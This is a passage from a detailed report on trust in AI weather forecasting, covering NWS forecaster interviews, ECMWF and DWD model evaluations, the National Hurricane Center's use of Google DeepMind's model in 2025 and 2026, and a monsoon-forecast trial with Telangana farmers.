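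The higher final ratings are only weak evidence that explanations build trust. Much of the information the forecasters read was favourable to the model, including the verification results, and no comparison group rated the model twice without reading that information. Forecasters might have lowered their ratings if the explanation had been just as clear but the verification results had been poor.

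### What forecasters said they needed

Before the interviews, the forecasters had rated 20 possible attributes of guidance as essential, useful or unnecessary, once for learning a new tool and once for using it on shift. At least half rated each of seven attributes essential in both situations. Three of these concerned verification: knowing how the guidance fails, how accurate it has been, and how it compares with other guidance. The other four were comparing the guidance with observations, interacting with it, knowing its input variables, and seeing which inputs had produced a particular output.

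Some of the forecasters' needs depended on whether they were learning a tool or using it on shift. When learning it, most wanted to examine its predictions for past cases, and at least half wanted to know how it produced its output and what data it was trained on. On shift, they cared more about comparing it with similar guidance for the same hour and seeing how its forecast had changed over time.

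Most forecasters said that details about the developers' identity and the name of the technique made the model more trustworthy. Yet neither is among the attributes that Cains and colleagues list as essential to at least half the forecasters. Information can therefore improve people's opinion of a model even if they don't need it to use the model well. A weather service that wants forecasters to rely on a model appropriately would do better to tell them when it fails than to describe the team that built it.

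Forecasters also judged the models by whether the output matched their own understanding of storms. One gave the storm-type model an 8 largely for this reason, but added that a mismatch would not have made it wrong. Checking for a match can reveal nonsensical output, but it can also lead forecasters to favour models that agree with them, even though a model can improve their decisions only when it disagrees with them and is right.

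### Explanation or a good record

The forecasters disagreed about how much they needed to know about a model's workings. One said they did not need to know what was in a model if it performed well: "I'm going to latch on to it right away". Another did not trust "black boxes", models whose workings users cannot see, and needed to understand a model and see it in action before believing in it.

These positions are closer than they sound. The forecaster who distrusted black boxes also said that a model's details mattered less once they trusted it, except for any particular sensitivity, such as to errors in humidity. Another thought it critical to know a model's strengths and limitations, but not necessarily how it worked. Explanation seems to have helped most of these forecasters mainly at the start, when they had no record of the model's performance, and later by showing where that record might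 not apply.

A good record can't show whether a model will handle weather unlike anything in that record. Suppose a hail model has done well for three summers on the Great Plains and a forecaster in Florida starts using it. Its record is little evidence of how it will do in Florida, but the forecaster can ask whether the training data included storms from there. Verification results sometimes need explaining too. One forecaster correctly read that a hail model did better with low-probability events, but doubted that reading because older models usually do badly with them.

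Explanations alone were not enough to earn the forecasters' trust either. The one who distrusted black boxes gave the hail model a final rating of 8 but still wanted personal experience with it before trusting it further. Another said that using a tool once or twice did not make it more trustworthy, and that it would take "multiple cases". Published results from elsewhere could persuade forecasters to try a model, but they wanted to see how it performed in their own area.

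Forecasters who try a model themselves can learn what its errors look like, but they can't reliably tell which of two models is better. Suppose one model correctly forecasts 80% of storms and another 70%, and a forecaster tries both on ten storms. If their errors are independent, the worse model has a 40% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. An office might need several seasons to collect enough severe hailstorms to tell the models apart, whereas a national verification programme can pool storms from every office.

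### How views changed between 2021 and 2023

*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters’ Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) combines the same 16 interviews with 13 later ones about models for coastal fog, so the two studies are not independent. The 29 interviews ran from October 2021 to July 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about halfway through.

In the early interviews, forecasters mostly looked forward to what AI might do, and those who had used it had usually done so in experiments. In the later interviews, more forecasters had used AI products in real forecasting and could name particular models. They also had more reservations, although the number of strong supporters stayed about the same. Familiarity seems to have made their opinions more specific without turning them against AI. But the later interviews were with different people and were all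 about fog, while the early ones were all about severe storms, so time may not explain the whole change.

Wirz and colleagues heard no participant oppose the use of AI in forecasting, but they point out that opponents may have declined to take part or kept their objections to themselves.

Calling a model AI made little difference to how forecasters judged it. In the storm interviews, Cains and colleagues described the models as AI to ten forecasters and only as "new guidance" to six, and found no meaningful differences in how the two groups assessed the models. However, groups this small would reveal only a large effect, and both versions of the materials named the technique, so a forecaster who knew what a neural network was could guess that the models were AI. Across both sets of interviews, 12 forecasters learned only at the end that the model was AI. None thought less of it, and some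 were more enthusiastic, including one who admitted they would probably assume it was better, though they knew this was not the right way to think about it.

Several forecasters were optimistic partly because they mistakenly thought that AI models keep learning from each new forecast. Developers usually retrain a model only occasionally, so one that missed a storm last month will probably miss a similar one today. A forecaster who assumes the model has learned from the miss may start trusting it again too soon.

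One forecaster who knew machine learning well feared that people would come to trust a tool and use it in conditions outside its training data. This forecaster worried most about rare extremes, because a model might have learned from only one example in a given county. Others feared for their jobs. Several expected to spend more time explaining forecasts to emergency managers and other users and less time examining guidance. They generally welcomed this, but it would leave less time for the independent analysis that Snellman wanted forecasters to keep doing.

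These interviews can't show what forecasters do under pressure. The storm interviews typically lasted an hour and a half, and forecasters could read about a prototype without having to issue warnings. On a busy shift, they may have only minutes. One forecaster said there was often no time during high-impact events to look into how products worked. Pressure might lead people to accept a model's output unchecked, or to ignore a new model and go back to familiar tools. To find out which is more common, researchers would need to watch real shifts or have forecasters work through past storms under a time limit, with some of the guidance wrong.

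### Global models and physical consistency

The hail and storm-type models were added to existing systems and used the output of physics-based models. The global models that services have adopted since then predict the whole atmosphere themselves. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made its model, AIFS, operational in February 2025. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the NWS's parent agency, introduced three AI-based systems that December, including one that combines AI and physics-based forecasts. US hurricane forecasters had already consulted a Google DeepMind model for a season. Germany's weather service, Deutscher Wetterdienst (DWD), put its own model, AICON, into full operation in March 2026.

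For *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology* (2026), Martin and Lin interviewed 18 people in or around US meteorology in 2025 and 2026. They found that physical consistency had become a main point of dispute. A company's chief executive recalled a workshop at which forecasters said they could not use an AI model because it lacked physical consistency, and a Google DeepMind researcher offered to optimise the model for whatever measures the forecasters cared about. The story is second-hand, and only four of the 18 interviewees were current or former NOAA or NWS staff, so the interviews are weak evidence of how common this objection is among forecasters on shift.

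The objection makes sense, however. In a physics-based model, equations tie temperature, pressure, wind and rain together. A machine learning model can predict each of these well on average and still produce an impossible combination, such as the executive's example of two feet of snow at 80°F (27°C). Forecasters who can't see how a model works can at least check whether its output makes physical sense. River and air-quality models also take weather forecasts as inputs, and often assume those forecasts are physically consistent.

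An early version of AIFS predicted negative rainfall in some places. In others it predicted more convective rain, which comes from showers and thunderstorms, than total rain. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes fixes for both faults. A final step now turns any negative rainfall into zero, and the model predicts convective rain as a fraction of the total, between 0 and 1, so it can't exceed the total.

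Retraining the new version without the limit on total rainfall erased most of the improvement in its rainfall forecasts. In this case, making the output more plausible also made it more accurate. The fix does not ensure that the model obeys deeper physical laws, such as the conservation of energy.

In *WP-MIP*, a comparison of models from weather centres around the world, McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues (2026) report that AI models make highly accurate ten-day forecasts but smooth out detail unrealistically. They trace much of this smoothing to training that minimises squared error. Forecasters can easily miss the fault because the maps still look believable.

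Suppose 40 millimetres of rain will fall in one of two equally likely valleys, and a model cannot determine which. If it forecasts all the rain in one valley, its total squared error is 0 when it is right and 40² + 40² = 3,200 when it is wrong, an average of 1,600. If it forecasts 20 millimetres in each, the error is always 20² + 20² = 800. The second forecast scores better, but a service that issues flood warnings when the forecast reaches 40 millimetres would warn neither valley.

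A model can have an excellent average score and still be weak on the days when warnings matter most. Whether good performance is enough reason to trust a model therefore depends on what the service measures. McTaggart-Cowan and colleagues are using their archive of forecasts to develop verification methods that test for such faults and check properties that meteorologists have tended to take for granted in physics-based models.

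### Case studies and daily comparison

ECMWF began releasing AIFS forecasts publicly in October 2023, so outside forecasters could try the model for more than a year before it became operational. Moldovan and colleagues argue that strong average scores are not enough to build trust, because forecasters want to see a model handle particular weather events and produce patterns they recognise, so they present two case studies from early 2025.

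AIFS predicted a snowstorm on the US Gulf Coast ten days ahead, earlier than ECMWF's physics-based model. The storm broke local records and had no clear parallel in the training data. For extreme rain in Queensland, Australia, both models forecast more than 300 millimetres in a day in some areas.

These cases show that AIFS can predict extreme events, but not how reliably it does so. Both are successes that the developers chose. A forecaster would also need to know how often the model predicted, ten days ahead, heavy snow that never fell. The developers' statistics for 2023 show that AIFS forecast more than 10 millimetres of rain in a day less often than it occurred. A forecaster who remembered only Queensland could easily expect too much of AIFS.

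DWD gave its forecasters much longer to evaluate AICON, and they did not have to rely on examples chosen by the developers. The model began running around the clock on 2 September 2025. For the next six months, forecasters compared it almost daily with ICON, the service's physics-based global model, and with other systems. Göcke, Jacob and colleagues (2026) say in *AICON* that the aim was to let forecasters learn the model's properties and build trust in it, and to collect their feedback for further development. DWD put the model into full operation only after this evaluation and a separate statistical verification, and AICON now contributes to the service's weather warnings.

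The forecasters found AICON useful and generally about as good as ICON for rain, temperature, wind and pressure. It handled rain along weather fronts better than showers and thunderstorms, and sometimes exaggerated the effect of mountains. It also tended to underestimate strong winds and produce smoother maps. The NWS forecasters wanted this kind of knowledge, which a forecaster can use directly, for instance by giving AICON less weight when a gale is possible.

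Göcke and colleagues built the model, and they summarise the forecasters' views without ratings or counts. Readers can't tell how many forecasters disagreed, whether their trust grew over the six months, or whether AICON improved the official forecasts.

The daily comparison also had gaps, because forecasters concentrated on Germany and Central Europe and mainly looked up to three days ahead. After about three days, AICON starts to produce unrealistically heavy rain at isolated points along coasts, including those of the Mediterranean. The developers found this by comparing the model with satellite-based rainfall estimates. Forecasters learned a great deal about the forecasts they examined over six months of careful use, but they had little chance of noticing this fault because it mostly appeared in other places and at longer lead times.

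AICON's forecasts for a given day also change less erratically from one run to the next than ICON's do. Göcke and colleagues measured this with an index that rises whenever a new forecast is further from the eventual outcome than the one before it. They suggest that forecasters may find a steadier model more trustworthy. Steady forecasts make planning easier, but they can still be inaccurate. A model that predicted winds of 60 kilometres an hour four times in a row would get a perfect score on this index even if the storm brought winds of 90.

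## Hurricane forecasters and Google DeepMind's model

The US National Hurricane Center in Miami, part of the National Weather Service, forecasts tropical storms and hurricanes in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific. In 2025 its forecasters began using a machine learning model from Google DeepMind. That season, the model predicted storm paths more accurately than the forecasters did at most lead times, even though they could consult its forecasts before issuing their own.

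Every six hours, the Center issues an official forecast of each active storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its highest sustained wind speed) up to five days ahead. The forecaster on duty also publishes a discussion of the reasoning behind it. These discussions are a rare record of how experts used a model's forecast before anyone knew whether it was right.

### From testing to daily use

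Before the Center used AI weather models in its forecasts, DeMaria (2024) tested several models' track and intensity forecasts up to seven days ahead, using the Center's own verification procedure. The Center also worked with Google DeepMind on a hurricane model, which Google calls WeatherNext. According to Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026), the developers trained the model on global weather data and records of nearly 5,000 past storms.

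In 2025 the model produced 50 forecasts at a time, each showing a different possible outcome. Meteorologists call such a set an ensemble. They can use its average, the ensemble mean, as a single forecast, and use the differences among the 50 forecasts to gauge how uncertain that forecast is.

The National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* explains that the Center and its partners tested AI models before forecasters used any of them for decisions. The DeepMind model began the 2025 season as an experiment, and forecasters started treating it as guidance as they gained experience with it.

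The Center let forecasters use the DeepMind model while they were still learning its weaknesses, which Germany's weather service did not do with AICON. Using it early carried some risk, but the model was one of many sources, and forecasters decided how much weight to give it.

After the season, Hogsett said the Center was ready to start using AI models regularly in its guidance. For 2026, the developers increased the scenarios for each storm from 50 to 1,000. FOX 5 Atlanta's *National Hurricane Center utilizes AI for storm tracking* reported that the Center planned to keep using the model alongside traditional ones while it evaluated the model's consistency over a longer period.

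*This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025), from the Miami television station Local 10, told readers that models like Google DeepMind's can learn from their mistakes and correct them in real time, a misconception that some NWS forecasters had also expressed in interviews.

### How the Center scores a forecast

After a storm, the Center reconstructs where the storm was centred and how strong its winds were. Track error is the distance between the forecast and reconstructed positions. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast and reconstructed wind speeds.

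Some storms are much easier to predict than others, so a small error does not always mean a good forecast. The Center therefore compares track errors with those of CLIPER5, a simple statistical model that uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms but no information about the present state of the atmosphere. The Center treats it as having no skill. The skill of any other forecast is:

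skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic track forecasts two days ahead in 2025, the baseline had an average error of 191.0 nautical miles (a nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres). The official forecast had an average error of 49.2 nautical miles, so its skill was 100 × (191.0 − 49.2) / 191.0 = 74.2%. The DeepMind ensemble mean had an average error of 41.4 nautical miles and a skill of 78.3%.

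Intensity forecasts have a similar baseline, which is needed to judge the 2025 season. The Center's skill at forecasting Atlantic intensity two days ahead rose slightly, from 39.4% in the previous five years to 40.7%, even though its average error was 37% larger. The baseline's error was 40% larger, because many storms strengthened unusually fast.

A fair comparison must also account for which model runs were available to forecasters. They have until 15:00 UTC to publish the forecast that starts from conditions at 12:00, but the 12:00 run of the main US global model, the GFS, is not ready until about 16:00. They have to use the 06:00 run, which started six hours earlier, and the storm may not be where that run predicted.

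The Center deals with this by smoothing the older forecast and shifting it to match the storm's observed position and strength at 12:00. If the 06:00 run put the storm 20 nautical miles too far east at 12:00, the Center moves the predicted track west. The Center's published comparison covers only guidance available in time, including these adjusted versions, so DeepMind's model did not gain its lead by using later information than the forecasters had.

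### The 2025 results

The Center issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, below the long-term average of about 325. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares those forecasts with the guidance, using only times when every model in the comparison had a forecast. Each cell below gives the official forecast's average error, followed by the DeepMind ensemble mean's. A knot is 1.85 kilometres an hour.

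| Hours ahead | Atlantic track (nautical miles) | Eastern Pacific track (nautical miles) | Atlantic intensity (knots) | Eastern Pacific intensity (knots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 / 19.6 | 18.0 / 18.3 | 6.1 / 7.1 | 5.4 / 6.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 / 26.4 | 27.3 / 27.5 | 9.3 / 9.4 | 7.9 / 8.6 |
| 48 | 49.2 / 41.4 | 41.1 / 38.7 | 13.1 / 12.3 | 10.3 / 11.5 |
| 72 | 81.4 / 66.5 | 52.6 / 45.3 | 14.6 / 14.6 | 10.5 / 12.9 |
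| 96 | 113.9 / 111.7 | 77.8 / 56.7 | 17.2 / 17.3 | 14.5 / 15.9 |
| 120 | 168.5 / 173.1 | 111.9 / 87.3 | 20.4 / 21.9 | 14.2 / 16.7 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind slightly outperformed the Center on Atlantic tracks from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" fits the skill scores, which differ by about four percentage points at 48 hours, but it understates the difference in error. DeepMind's error was 16% smaller than the Center's at 48 hours and 18% smaller at 72. None of the other 11 models and combinations of models in the comparison beat the Center's official forecast at any of those lead times. They included the corrected consensus, which combines several models according to their past performance and tries to remove their known biases.

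In the eastern Pacific, the model's advantage over the official forecast began later. The two were about equally accurate for the first day and a half, but the model was more accurate from two days onward, with a 27% smaller error at four days. The Center's own track forecasts there were more accurate than in any previous year at most lead times, so a poor year for the forecasters does not explain the model's advantage.

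In the Atlantic, the official intensity forecasts and DeepMind's model were similarly accurate at most lead times. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate at every lead time. Rapid intensification is a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, report that the official forecasts caught more of these cases in the Atlantic than any guidance available in real time, and scored better on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms.

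*The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model* (Freedman, 2025), a CNN article, reports that forecasters credited the DeepMind model with letting them reach the "holy grail" of accurately predicting rapid changes in intensity. The model may well have helped, but the official forecasts of these rapid changes were better than the model's own, so the forecasters must have added something from other guidance, aircraft measurements or their own judgement.

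One AI model's success is also weak evidence that another will do well. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that the European Centre's AI model forecast storm tracks well in 2025 but did worse than a simple baseline on intensity. It badly underestimated strong storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms, but they have not yet applied it to the ensemble that forecasters prefer. Until they do, a forecaster could reasonably use the model's track forecasts and ignore its intensity forecasts.

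### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots (185 miles an hour), tying the record for an Atlantic hurricane at landfall. It killed 45 people in Jamaica, according to preliminary figures. Melissa is the storm people most often cite as evidence that the DeepMind model improved the Center's forecasts.

On the afternoon of 23 October, Melissa was a disorganised tropical storm with winds of 40 knots. Philippe Papin, the forecaster on duty, wrote in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that all 50 members of the DeepMind ensemble showed the storm becoming a major hurricane, with winds of at least 96 knots. Papin followed the ensemble and forecast winds reaching 125 knots in four days. Some of the physics-based regional models predicted an even stronger storm.

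In the same forecast, Papin accepted the DeepMind model's prediction of the storm's strength but was more cautious about its track. Since that morning, the DeepMind mean had jumped from the north-eastern side of the guidance to the south-western side. Papin moved the official track only slightly south, to a blend of DeepMind and the corrected consensus.

By the morning of 25 October, Melissa's winds were at 60 knots, and about 40 of the 50 members showed it reaching Category 5, the highest hurricane category, which starts at 137 knots. Papin was more cautious because the track was still uncertain, writing in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025), "I am not ready to forecast that intensity yet". The official forecast peaked at 135 knots. For the track, Papin gave weight to the DeepMind and European AI models because they had been the most accurate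 that season.

Even this forecast was too low in the short term. It put Melissa at 100 knots by 8 a.m. the next day, but the National Hurricane Center estimated 120 knots at 5 a.m. (*Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 20*, 2025). The Center had already forecast, almost three days before landfall, that Melissa would reach Category 5. It had never before forecast Category 5 for a storm that was only Category 1 at the time.

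Papin's hesitation probably did little harm. In the discussion where he stopped just short of forecasting Category 5, he also urged Jamaicans to finish all preparations that day. Shortly before landfall, the National Hurricane Center noted in another discussion that there was no practical difference between Category 4 and Category 5, because both would bring catastrophic wind damage.

The Center and Google agree that the model helped, but they give it different amounts of credit. In their preview of the season's results, Cangialosi and colleagues attribute forecasters' greater confidence in aggressive forecasts to better regional hurricane models and the new AI ensembles. In *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, Reinhart reports that official intensity forecasts for Melissa had smaller errors than all the guidance up to four days ahead. For track forecasts, Reinhart rates the DeepMind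 model as comparable to the official forecast or slightly better.

Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* (2026) focuses on the model, though it also mentions physics-based models, satellites and aircraft. In Google's account, the model predicted a Category 5 landfall in Jamaica five days ahead with 80% confidence, and this helped the Center make its historic forecast. The Center's official forecast five days ahead was for Category 4, not Category 5, though even that was remarkable for what was then a weak tropical storm.

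Google also puts the model's confidence at nearly 100% three days before landfall. Papin counted about 40 of the 50 ensemble members at roughly that time, so Google may be describing a later run. Those 40 members amount to an 80% chance only if the ensemble is calibrated, which is hard to check for storms this rare. The Atlantic had only three Category 5 hurricanes in 2025, and even that was exceptionally many.

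The discussions are strong evidence that the model influenced the forecast. However, they do not show what Papin would have forecast without it, and the regional models were also predicting a very strong hurricane. No one has measured how many lives the extra warning saved, although Evan Thompson, the head of Jamaica's weather service, told Google that early evacuation and better preparation save lives.

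In the same season as Melissa, the Center made large errors in forecasting the intensity of Humberto, which strengthened rapidly, and Jerry, which did not strengthen as predicted. Hogsett was wary of judging a tool by a single storm and said that traditional models had done better in other cases.

### When a model beats the experts who can see it

Hogsett advised the public to focus on the official forecast, calling it "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast" over many storms. This was a fair summary of how it compared with older models. From 2023 to 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were about as good as the best consensus and better than every individual model available for all three years. But the statement does not fit the track results for 2025 alone. It also left out the DeepMind model, which had been available for only part of one year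 and is the main reason someone might now ask whether to rely on the official forecast.

Forecasters could have matched the model's accuracy by copying it. Their average track error was larger, so their departures from the model must have made the forecast worse on average. A compromise would have helped, because the point halfway between two forecast positions can't be further from the storm than those positions are on average. If the Center had moved each of its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts halfway towards the DeepMind forecast, its average error would have been at most (49.2 + 41.4) / 2 = 45.3 nautical miles, about 8% lower than it was.

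In hindsight, forecasters relied too little on the model's track forecasts. Papin trusted the model more because of its record, but that record was still short, so this was not algorithm aversion.

The 48-hour comparison covers 135 Atlantic forecasts, but they come from about 11 named storms. Forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same way, so 20 of them provide much less evidence than 20 independent forecasts would. One or two unusual storms can also change the average substantially. In 2025, the Center's track errors were much larger for Imelda and Fernand than for Erin or Melissa. And when a dozen models are compared, one will rank first each year even if several are equally good.

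Still, luck probably doesn't explain the whole result. The model led in two ocean basins, and in Google's tests on storms from 2023 and 2024, its three-day forecasts were as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The lead times at which it is better are less clear, because at day four its advantage had almost disappeared in the Atlantic but was largest in the eastern Pacific.

Hogsett, John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez helped write Google's paper on the model, and Cangialosi and Martinez also helped write the Center's verification report. The Center calculates its scores with a fixed formula, which leaves little room for favouritism, so the connection is a reason to give the scores more weight than the praise.

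The Center also wants its forecasts to be consistent from one update to the next, as well as accurate. If the predicted track swings from one side of a city to the other every six hours, officials may order an evacuation, cancel it and order it again. Local 10 reports that the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy to avoid such swings. From 2023 to 2025, the Center's forecasts for four and five days ahead changed less between updates than those of the leading physics-based models and consensus products. DeepMind's model was too new for that comparison.

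When a model's forecast jumps, a forecaster who moves only part of the way toward it will be steadier and more accurate if the next run tends to jump back. If the jump tends to last, the same caution delays the right forecast, and people who have just come into the storm's path lose hours of warning. Researchers could find out how much accuracy the Center loses to consistency by checking whether its extra error occurs mainly after the model has made a large jump.

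Forecasters also have to explain their warnings. An emergency manager deciding whether to evacuate hospitals will want to know why a weak storm is expected to become catastrophic, and "the model predicts it" explains little. Google's researchers do not fully understand how the model predicts intensity so well from data too coarse to show a hurricane's core in detail. Hogsett listed the need to understand why an AI system produced its result as one of the technology's disadvantages.

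But a forecaster can often explain a forecast without being able to explain the model. On 25 October, Papin pointed out that Melissa had become better aligned vertically, that the winds higher in the atmosphere that could disrupt it were weakening, and that the sea beneath it was at 30 to 31°C. These were sound physical reasons to expect rapid strengthening, whatever the ensemble showed. For the track forecast, Papin cited the AI models' results that season. A model's good record is a legitimate reason to follow its forecast, and a forecaster's duty to explain is a weak reason to issue a less accurate one.

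A better argument against relying on the model alone for track forecasts is that, as Hogsett noted, AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so a combination may be more accurate than either. At 48 hours in the Atlantic, the corrected consensus had an average error of 52.5 nautical miles, against 41.4 for DeepMind. If their errors were unrelated, the best blend would put about 62% of the weight on DeepMind and 38% on the consensus. If their errors had a correlation of about 0.8, the best blend would give the consensus no weight. The correlation can't be calculated from the season's averages, but the Center could calculate it from the individual forecasts, which it has.

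On the evidence from 2025, it was sensible for forecasters to start their track forecasts from the DeepMind model, or from a consensus that gives it a large weight, and to depart from it for a specific reason, such as new aircraft data or a sudden jump. The Center could then score those departures separately, and forecasters would have good reason to keep making them if they reduced the error. For intensity, forecasters had no reason to defer to the model based on the 2025 results.

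### The 2026 season

The following season was a fairer test of how forecasters used the model, because they started the season knowing how well it had done. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center and another co-author of Google's paper, compiled results for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific up to 6 September. Local 10 reported that the model again had the most accurate track forecasts of any publicly available guidance, with errors up to 30% smaller than the Center's at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and the corrected consensus was more accurate than either.

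Caution about a new tool doesn't easily explain a gap of 30%. By the same geometric argument as before, moving the official five-day forecasts halfway towards the model's would have cut their average error by at least 15%. The Center may have decided that steadier forecasts were worth the larger error, but that is a lot of accuracy to give up.

Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the westernmost islands of Hawaii in early September, shows what the Center gets in return. In the three days before its closest approach, the storm's track shifted well to the east. The DeepMind model had the smallest average track error for Lowell, but its forecasts swung back and forth before settling on the eastward shift, while the Center's forecasts moved east gradually. Franklin judged that the official forecast found the right track sooner and with steadier timing. The model could still have the smaller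 average error because the average covers every forecast for the storm, while Franklin looked at successive forecasts for one critical moment near land.

The 2026 results resemble the 2025 results for the eastern Pacific more than those for the Atlantic. A very strong El Niño suppressed Atlantic storms, and the basin produced only ten named storms and one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). The eastern Pacific had 20 named storms, ten of them hurricanes. The one Atlantic hurricane did not form until 7 October, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026), so Franklin's figures include no Atlantic hurricanes.

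Isaias hit the Florida coast near Destin on 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane, a month after those figures end. The Center published its full results for 2025 in March 2026, and a similar report on the 2026 season would show how well the model forecast Isaias and the season's other storms. Even then, forecasters will have only one hurricane from 2026 to judge whether the model has kept its lead in the Atlantic.

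## Monsoon forecasts sent to Indian farmers

Indian farmers who depend on the summer monsoon make most of their planting decisions once a year, often without any forecast for their own district. They therefore have fewer chances to judge a forecast than hurricane forecasters, who see new model runs every six hours and learn within days which were right. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent 38 million farmers weekly forecasts, produced partly by AI models, of when continuous rain would start in their area. An earlier trial in the southern state of Telangana gives the best evidence of what farmers do with such a forecast, although the forecast in that trial did not come from an AI weather model.

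### Why the start of the rains matters

A farmer without irrigation has to choose crops, prepare land and buy seed before knowing when the rains will come. The first few wet days can make seeds sprout, but a dry spell afterwards can kill the seedlings. Arun Shanker, a crop scientist in Hyderabad, warned in *India’s AI monsoon predictions inspire investment* that a wrong early forecast can mean "seedling mortality, re-sowing costs, and lost season time". Waiting also carries a risk, because crops planted late have less time to grow.

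Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, estimated how much a late monsoon reduces crop yields, using district data from 1997 to 2022. When the rains start three weeks late, rice yields fall by about 2 to 3.4% and cotton yields by 5.2 to 8.6%. The losses remain after accounting for the season's total rainfall, so timing itself matters. A farmer who expects early rain therefore has good reason to plant more, especially cotton, a cash crop.

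Farmers usually form their expectations from past knowledge and word of mouth, according to the Human-Centered Weather Forecasts Initiative (2025), a University of Chicago group that worked on the ministry's programme. When Burlig and colleagues surveyed farmers in Telangana, 65% had heard something about the coming season, mostly from other farmers. Fewer than 10% had information from the government or agricultural advisers. Some expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others, and nearly half of the variation was between farmers in the same village.

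The best-known official forecast is little help to farmers. Each May the India Meteorological Department, the national weather service, predicts when the monsoon will reach Kerala, at the country's southern tip. Burlig and colleagues cite research that found virtually no correlation between that date and the start of the rains elsewhere in India. The Department also forecasts the season's total rainfall, but farmers can't use that to tell when to sow.

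### The Telangana trial

Burlig and colleagues randomly assigned 100 villages to receive a forecast and 100 to receive nothing. Another 50 were offered insurance against a late monsoon. The study excluded villages with a lot of irrigation and included about five farmers from each of the 250 villages. In May 2022, interviewers visited the forecast villages and offered farmers a prediction of when the monsoon would start, about 40 days ahead, and more than 85% accepted.

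Interviewers first told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the monsoon's true start in 37 of the past 50 years, and right in each of the last ten. They then said that the monsoon would probably start between 11 and 19 June, that a dry spell would follow, and that continuous rain would come after 29 June. ICRISAT, a crop research institute that had worked in the region for over 50 years, helped run the trial so that farmers would find the forecast credible.

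To measure beliefs, interviewers gave each farmer ten beans to spread across the *kartes*, local calendar periods of about two weeks, according to when they thought the monsoon would start. They repeated the exercise in June. The forecast was right. Farmers in villages without it were off by 0.70 kartes on average, or about ten days. Those in forecast villages were off by 0.52 kartes, or about seven days, a 26% smaller error (p = 0.031). If the forecast had no effect, there would be about a 3% chance of seeing a difference at least this large.

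Because the forecast matched the true date, farmers had also moved about 26% of the way towards the forecast. People in laboratory experiments on advice usually move slightly further. A much larger move would probably have been justified. If both sets of errors follow a bell curve, the typical error was about 12 days for the farmers and 6 for the forecast. The best estimate would then be 12² / (12² + 6²) = 0.8, or 80%, of the way to the forecast. This figure is rough because the farmers' errors come from a single season and a forecast's results on past years can overstate its accuracy. The farmers also had only the interviewers' word for the forecast's record, so some caution was reasonable.

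### Opposite responses to the same forecast

The forecast was for an average start to the monsoon, which was bad news for farmers who had expected early rain and good news for those who had expected late rain. Burlig and colleagues divided farmers into three equal groups by their original expectations and compared each group with similar farmers in villages without the forecast.

| Effect of the forecast | Farmers who had expected early rain | Farmers who had expected late rain | p-value for the difference |
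|---|---|---|---|
| Land planted | −22% (p = 0.003) | +21% (p = 0.061) | 0.001 |
| Growing a crop for sale | No clear change | +17 percentage points (p = 0.005) | 0.032 |
| Spending on seed, fertiliser, labour and other inputs | −9% (p = 0.417) | +31% (p = 0.017) | 0.019 |
| Overall farm investment, in standard deviations | −0.08 (p = 0.256) | +0.31 (p = 0.001) | below 0.001 |

Farmers who had expected an average start barely changed their investment (0.03 standard deviations, p = 0.588). Many farmers acted sensibly on the forecast, some by investing more and others by investing less, but these changes roughly cancelled out across all three groups. Looking only at the average would have made it seem that farmers had ignored the forecast.

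The researchers had planned to use two groups. They switched to three because about 40% of farmers already expected the monsoon in the forecast period, so the forecast was neither good nor bad news for them. Other ways of grouping the farmers gave similar results.

It is less clear whether farmers benefited from these decisions. Among farmers who had expected early rain, those who received the forecast produced 25% less than similar farmers without it (p = 0.039) and made about $400 less from farming (p = 0.089). Forecast recipients who had expected late rain spent more but did not clearly earn more. Heavy floods in July damaged many crops, and this group may have lost more because they had invested more. Among the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, those who had expected late rain and received the forecast produced 57% more than similar farmers without it (p = 0.019). But the difference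 in profit could still have been due to chance, and the researchers had not planned this comparison beforehand.

Households in forecast villages consumed 7% more food, an increase from $13.22 to about $14.09 per person over 30 days (p = 0.040). But food was one of five measures of well-being, and the more measures researchers test, the more likely one is to look significant by chance. Burlig and colleagues corrected for this, which raised the figure from 0.040 to 0.249, so the food result alone is weak evidence. An index combining all five measures rose by 0.06 standard deviations (p = 0.048).

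Farmers reported more trust in the forecast as the season went on. By the end, those whose crops had flooded rated their trust at 7.1 out of 10 on average, and the others rated theirs at 6.8. The flooded farmers evidently did not blame a forecast of the monsoon's start for a flood weeks later. But the farmers saw the forecast for only one season, and it succeeded, so the trial can't show how they would have reacted to a failure like those in Brazil and Zimbabwe.

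### Was the Telangana forecast AI?

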